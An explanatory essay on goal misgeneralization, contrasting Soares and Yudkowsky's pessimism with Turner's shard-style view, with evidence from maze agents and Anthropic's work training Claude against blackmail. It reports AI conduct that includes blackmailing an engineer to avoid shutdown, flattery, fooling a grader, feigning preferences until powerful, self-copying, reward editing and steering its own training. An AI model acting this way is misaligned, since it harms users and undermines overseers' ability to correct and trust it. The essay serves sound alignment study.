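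Some researchers, such as Plaut in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, use "misgeneralization" for any incorrect behavior under distribution shift. Plaut argues that many safety failures are of this kind. Without the word "goal", the term doesn't imply anything about what the AI wants or used to want, so Soares's objection hardly applies. The broader term also doesn't distinguish an AI that competently does the wrong thing from one that is merely confused.

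Plaut argues that designers cannot avoid distribution shift in general settings, and that no reward function they write or learn in advance will be "universally correct". He therefore wants AI systems to detect unfamiliar or uncertain situations so that they can act cautiously in them. A system that does this reliably could avoid some disasters without anyone settling whether it has a wrong concept or a mixture of goals. But a system could detect an unfamiliar situation without being disposed to hold back. For example, the mixed-goals AI might build a power plant even if it recognized that nobody had ever let it build one before.

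## How does training shape an AI's goals?

Soares's complaint about the word "misgeneralization" depends on his view that designers have little control over the goals that training produces. They can observe how a system behaves and decide what to reward, but they can't write its goals directly. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind who speaks only for himself on the subject, agrees that an AI doesn't simply adopt its reward as its goal, but he is much more hopeful than Soares about what it might come to value instead. Turner's main essays on this date from 2022, before Soares's post.

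### Why Soares expects unintended drives

Soares makes the latest version of his case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Chapter 4 is titled "You Don't Get What You Train For". In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online supplement, they use squirrels to explain the idea.

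A squirrel that hides nuts is more likely to survive the winter and breed. In principle, it could hide them as part of a plan to have descendants, but that would take a brain that understands winter, food, mating and the links between them. Squirrels' ancestors had to survive winters without such a brain, so natural selection favored those with a simple urge to hide nuts, which worked even though they didn't understand why.

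Yudkowsky and Soares think something similar happens in gradient descent, the method that adjusts a network's parameters bit by bit to improve its results in training. Gradient descent strengthens whichever mechanism most easily produces better behavior right away, and the designers see the behavior but not the mechanism. Yudkowsky and Soares think it fairly likely that an AI will pick up many shallow urges before it can plan long-term, and that a superintelligent AI will inherit a messy set of goals from those urges. Their argument doesn't depend entirely on this route, because they expect any method of growing a mind to run into complications of some kind.

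Yudkowsky and Soares use flattery as their present-day example. Training often reinforced language models for flattering users, and the two writers think the models ended up with something like a basic drive to flatter, which operates even when a user is at risk of psychosis. The example shows a drive persisting where it is no longer useful, but it is weak evidence for goal misgeneralization in particular. If human raters rewarded flattery, the feedback was wrong, and the failure is at least partly misspecification.

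The book keeps both AIs from Soares's 2023 post, slightly changed. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, one possible AI drugs people so that they express happiness. Another has a strange internal preference, best satisfied by something as different from human flourishing as the sweetener sucralose is from sugar. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that whatever behavior designers train, they will almost certainly fail to give an AI drives that stay aligned with human well-being outside training.

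Neither the squirrel example nor the primate example in Soares's post shows that nearly everything a mind might aim at instead would be bad for us. That claim is much stronger than the one the squirrel example illustrates.

### Why Turner thinks a mismatch can be harmless

Turner starts from the mechanics of training. In one of his examples, a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, such as recognizing trash and moving the arm towards it. The robot was probably processing information about the trash at the time, not about the button, so the press doesn't especially tend to make it care about button presses. If the robot later understands what the button does, it may even have a reason not to press it, because doing so would make the robot want to press buttons, and less trash would get put away.

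*Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (Turner, 2022) describes a loss function as a chisel. A loss function computes how badly a network did, and training adjusts the network to make that number smaller, so it plays much the same role as reward with the sign reversed. A chisel doesn't have to look like the statue. Similarly, someone teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws, even though the trainer doesn't care about lifted paws. Nobody would call it a failure if the dog learned to stand on command instead of learning to value lifting its paws.

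On Turner's view, a mismatch between the reward and what the AI learns to value isn't a failure in itself. This fits poorly with Langosco's definition of goal misgeneralization, which treats the reward function as the intended objective. In Turner's dog example, the rule for giving treats differs from what the trainer intends. Shah's definition fits Turner's view better because it compares the system's goal with what the designers wanted.

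In the essay, Turner mainly criticizes a two-step plan for building safe AI. Designers first write an objective that captures what people want so well that a very intelligent system could safely maximize it, and then get the AI to care only about that objective. Turner thinks that both steps are extremely hard and that neither is necessary. Suppose designers want diamonds, and they build an AI that cares about a grader's estimate of how many diamonds a plan will produce. The AI doesn't care about diamonds, so it will prefer a plan that fools the grader into giving a higher estimate, if it can find one. Turner would rather use a training objective to produce an AI that values diamonds, and then discard the objective.

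Turner supports this with human psychology. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends acts out of loyalty to them, not to set off his brain's reward system, even though past rewards helped form that loyalty. Turner calls such values "inner alignment failures" relative to the brain's reward circuitry and thinks we should be glad of them. He contrasts the soldier with a woman who had an electrode implanted in her brain to relieve chronic pain. It also gave her intense pleasure, and over two years she neglected her family and hygiene to spend whole days pressing the button that activated it.

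The soldier is a good counterexample to the idea that learned values must match the reward to be good. The example is less useful for predicting what an AI will value, because human brains come with social instincts that AI training may lack. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes treats those instincts as apparent proof that some reward functions can produce agents that aren't ruthless, but says he doesn't have all the answers about how the instincts do this or whether designers could copy them.

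Turner doesn't claim to know how to produce good values reliably either. He says the "bottleneck hard problem" is predicting how training signals turn into an AI's internal motivations. In 2022 he thought an AI would rarely learn to pursue reward itself, partly because early in training it wouldn't have learned about reward yet. He later realized that language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning could strengthen thoughts about it. He now considers reward-seeking more likely, though he still doesn't expect it to arise spontaneously from ordinary reinforcement learning.

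### Where the two agree and where they part

Turner makes much the same complaint about the word "misgeneralization" as Soares does with his mixed-goals AI. He imagines designers who want an AI to care about bananas, but the AI cares about fruit in general and pretends to prefer bananas until it is powerful enough to do as it likes. In Turner's view, the AI never had the values its designers thought it had, so the example shows no separate tendency for "alignment" to fail to generalize.

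Turner shares the broader worry that a word can lead people to accept a conclusion without an argument for it. He objects to "reward" because it suggests something the AI finds attractive, and he uses "cognition-updater" instead in his own argument. One reader replied that it would be better to wait until someone draws a wrong conclusion and then correct the argument than to assume people are confused because of the words they use. Soares could answer that he has met people who draw the wrong conclusion, though he hasn't shown that the word caused it.

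Soares and Turner disagree about what happens if training partly succeeds. Turner supposes that an AI comes to care about bananas midway through training. It then has a reason to steer the rest of its training so that it keeps caring about them, since otherwise the world would end up with fewer bananas. The AI could therefore preserve an early success as it becomes more capable, whereas Soares predicts a "sharp left turn", in which greater capability undoes what looked like success. But Turner's argument applies equally to bad values, since an AI that had come to value electricity would have the same reason to keep valuing it.

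Turner also thinks the target is larger than Soares does. He expects an AI to learn many values by default, as people do, and he doesn't think all of them need to match ours. Someone who wants apples and bananas can buy both on one trip to the shop, and an AI that cares about people and paperclips might find a plan that serves both. He believes people would survive as long as the AI "meaningfully cares" about human-compatible values, though he accepts that a value could be too weak to count. Soares also expects a mixture, his "thousand shards of desire", so they disagree about whether any of those desires would be for people's well-being, and strong enough to survive competition with the rest.

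The two sides may disagree partly because they have different kinds of AI in mind. One forum commenter found Turner's arguments sensible for systems that mostly imitate human text and then learn from ratings of their answers, but not for systems that search much harder for new strategies.

### What can human evolution tell us about AI training?

Soares and Yudkowsky rely heavily on the example of natural selection, which favored genetic fitness but produced creatures who want other things. Turner grants that this proves such a mismatch is possible, and he uses the example himself to show that selecting for reward needn't produce a system that seeks reward. But he calls the analogy "relatively loose" and prefers to compare AI training with what happens in a single human brain.

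He thinks this comparison is closer because a brain, like a neural network, learns through many small updates, some of them driven by reward. Evolution changes the genome, which sets up the brain and its reward system before learning starts. There are also far more cases of brains forming values, since billions of people have done so, each in slightly different conditions.

Pope (2023) makes a related objection in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. Animals go through billions of learning steps during their lives, but what they learn is lost when they die, and evolution keeps only a slight change in the balance of inherited traits. Pope argues that human capabilities grew suddenly for reasons specific to evolution. If so, that growth is a poor guide to AI training, where updates go directly into the network that the designers keep.

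Yudkowsky and Soares accept that natural selection and gradient descent differ, but they think the differences make good values *less* likely in AIs. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, from the same supplement, they point out that the human genome has about three billion DNA bases, roughly 750 megabytes, to specify an entire brain. That left no room for a complete guide to when lying is advantageous. Our ancestors also had to look trustworthy before they were clever enough to judge when a lie was safe, and the simplest way to look like a good friend was to be one. Gradient descent adjusts every parameter in a network directly, so it can store a vast number of conversational patterns. The network could therefore seem honest in each situation without caring about honesty, much as it can predict what a drunk person will say without getting drunk.

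This is a reasonable answer to anyone who hopes that AI will become kind because humans did, but it also weakens the argument from evolution. If genome size affects which values emerge, then what happened to primates is limited evidence about systems with no such bottleneck, and the case for pessimism has to rest mainly on how gradient descent behaves.

Turner's preferred comparison also leaves some cause for concern. In it, evolution corresponds to the programmers, and a person's lifetime of learning corresponds to AI training. Evolution gave people a taste for sugar and an urge to explore, which worked well for a long time. But these drives later led people to eat ice cream and explore video games from the sofa, which would have surprised a programmer in evolution's place.

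### Can further learning correct a bad goal?

The argument so far is about an AI whose training ends before it meets new situations. Byrnes argued in an online discussion that if an AI never stops learning, its misgeneralized goals would usually correct themselves. When its learned value function overestimates how much reward a plan will bring, the AI carries out the plan, gets less reward than expected and lowers its estimate.

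In CoinRun, for example, an agent that ran past the coin would earn nothing at the end wall. If it were still learning, it would gradually stop expecting a reward there. This fits the finding that agents ignored the coin less often when its position sometimes varied in training.

Byrnes allows two exceptions. The first is a plan that can't be undone, such as the AI copying itself onto other computers or editing its own reward function. As he explains in *Reward Function Design*, the reward function updates the AI's values only after the AI has carried out the plan, which may be too late. The second is a situation that the AI deliberately avoids. Many people avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to get addicted. The drug would trigger their brain's reward system, but they never take it, so their low opinion of it never changes. Some alcoholics go further and take disulfiram, which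 makes drinking unpleasant, and so in effect edit their reward function to match their values.

Byrnes asks the reader to consider staying away from drugs from a programmer's point of view. It is admirable in a person, but an AI that avoids experiences that would change its values, or rewrites the source of its rewards, is hard to predict and correct.

His opponent in the discussion thought the exceptions would cover most of the cases that matter. The human reward system doesn't determine whether people value minds that run on computers, and a very capable AI would face many such questions. It might also prevent further changes to its own values once they were coherent. Byrnes agreed that people couldn't write a reward function reliable enough to judge an AI's behavior all the way to superintelligence.

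Further learning also pulls the AI towards the reward function, which may itself be wrong. Byrnes points out that a penalty for lying can look exactly like a penalty for getting caught lying, and he expects an AI to learn to avoid getting caught. His argument is therefore most reassuring about mistakes that are small, reversible and detectable by whatever computes the reward. Both of Soares's AIs could be corrected after a minor mistake, but not after one of them had locked everyone in a cell.

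### Evidence from maze-solving agents

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Turner and several colleagues made an early attempt to look for goals inside a network. They studied a network from Langosco's maze experiments that had been trained with the cheese in a small region at the top right. Eleven of its channels, or grids of numbers, tracked the cheese's position, and by changing these numbers the researchers could sometimes send the agent to a spot with no cheese. The network pursued more than one goal, and which one it followed depended on the maze.

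Unusually, this evidence covers internal representations as well as behavior. It supports Turner's expectation that training produces several values that matter in different situations, but Soares's AI with mixed goals also has several values. Results from one small network can't show which mixtures of values are safe.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied behavior on a much larger scale. Their agents moved through 8 × 8 mazes to reach an object with a particular color and shape, such as a red cross. An agent earned 1 point for reaching the object and lost 0.1 points for each step that didn't reach it. Twelve agents trained on a single object for 3 million steps. The researchers then trained eight copies of each agent for another 3 million steps, each copy on one of eight objects. This produced 96 two-stage agents, for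 a total of 108.

Each test maze contained two objects, and the researchers recorded which one the agent reached first. They tested all 276 pairs from a set of 24 objects 100 times each. The set included a color and two shapes that the agents had never seen. The agents had never been trained how to choose between two new objects, so their choices could have been erratic.

Brown and Young tested for this by giving each object a score for each agent. If the scores describe the agent well, the probability that it picks A over B is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores. Suppose a red cross scores 2, a black cross 1 and a black ring 0. The agent should pick the red cross over the black cross 73% of the time, the black cross over the black ring 73% of the time, and the red cross over the black ring 88% of the time. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs.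 In 89.73% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often, so the agents had fairly consistent preferences even though nobody had trained them to.

The agents' preferences generally depended more on shape than on color, a known tendency of this type of network. Agents continued to value what they had learned to value in the first stage throughout the second, even when it was irrelevant to the second task. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about the new one. For example, an agent that went from red crosses to red rings would already be drawn to red, so it would learn less about rings. Reversing the order of the stages could therefore change an agent's final preferences considerably.

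Brown and Young then built a simple model that predicts an agent's choices from its training history. The model represents the agent's preferences with a few numbers and simulates how training would change them. It predicted choices accurately even for types of training sequence that they hadn't used to fit it.

These results measure behavior. The researchers' model describes that behavior with a few numbers, but fitting them doesn't show that the network contains anything similar. Soares can point out that the reward did not require a preference for shapes over colors, and that old values survived new training. But the results help Turner more, because the preferences that the reward did not require were predictable. It is unclear how far this predictability extends beyond mazes with a dozen possible goals.

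### Evidence from language models

In tests, language models had sometimes done things like blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Each test was a fictional scenario that gave the model a goal and an unethical way to pursue it. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) looked for training that would prevent such behavior in Claude, the company's language model, in situations unlike the training examples.

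The team began with about 10,000 examples in which an AI faced a similar temptation and didn't give in. Training on these only reduced the average rate of misbehavior in three test scenarios from 22% to 15%. They then generated new responses with instructions that encouraged ethical reasoning, and removed the instructions before training. The AI in the new examples still resisted temptation, but it now tended to explain why, and the rate fell to about 3%.

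The most efficient examples were less like the test. In them, a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. Training on 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of these conversations lowered the rate to about 1%, the same improvement that had taken about 85 million tokens of test-like examples. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. The rate was 19% when the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

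In a separate experiment, the team trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, which reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The benefits of such documents persisted through later reinforcement learning on tasks designed to discourage harmful behavior.

The first result fits Soares's view well. The examples showed the right action in situations close to the test, yet most of the misbehavior remained. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on scenarios similar to the test, had a blackmail rate near zero but also misbehaved more often than later models in very different situations. But the later results support Turner's belief that designers can learn which training will carry over. They are also evidence against a simple version of Soares's claim, in which the training designers choose has little influence on what an AI does in unfamiliar situations.

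None of these percentages measures an inner goal. The team found that models that remembered more of the constitution also behaved better, and suggested that the models had "somewhat" internalized it. However, the models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe. Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out that a model would take catastrophic action in a situation they haven't tested.

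Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on only two classes of Claude model, Sonnet and Haiku. They have seen no sign that their methods weaken as models become more capable, but they accept that this could happen, so the results don't rule out Soares's sharp left turn. They also don't believe the methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training tasks encouraged cheating.

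Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found a further reason why training on good behavior may not be enough. They had models read documents about the principles they should follow, then trained them on examples of good behavior. As in the mazes, the effect of training depended on the system's history, and two models trained on the same examples could adopt different values if they had read different documents. Turner sees this as another tool for shaping an AI's values, but it also means that designers can't tell from the examples alone which values a model will learn.
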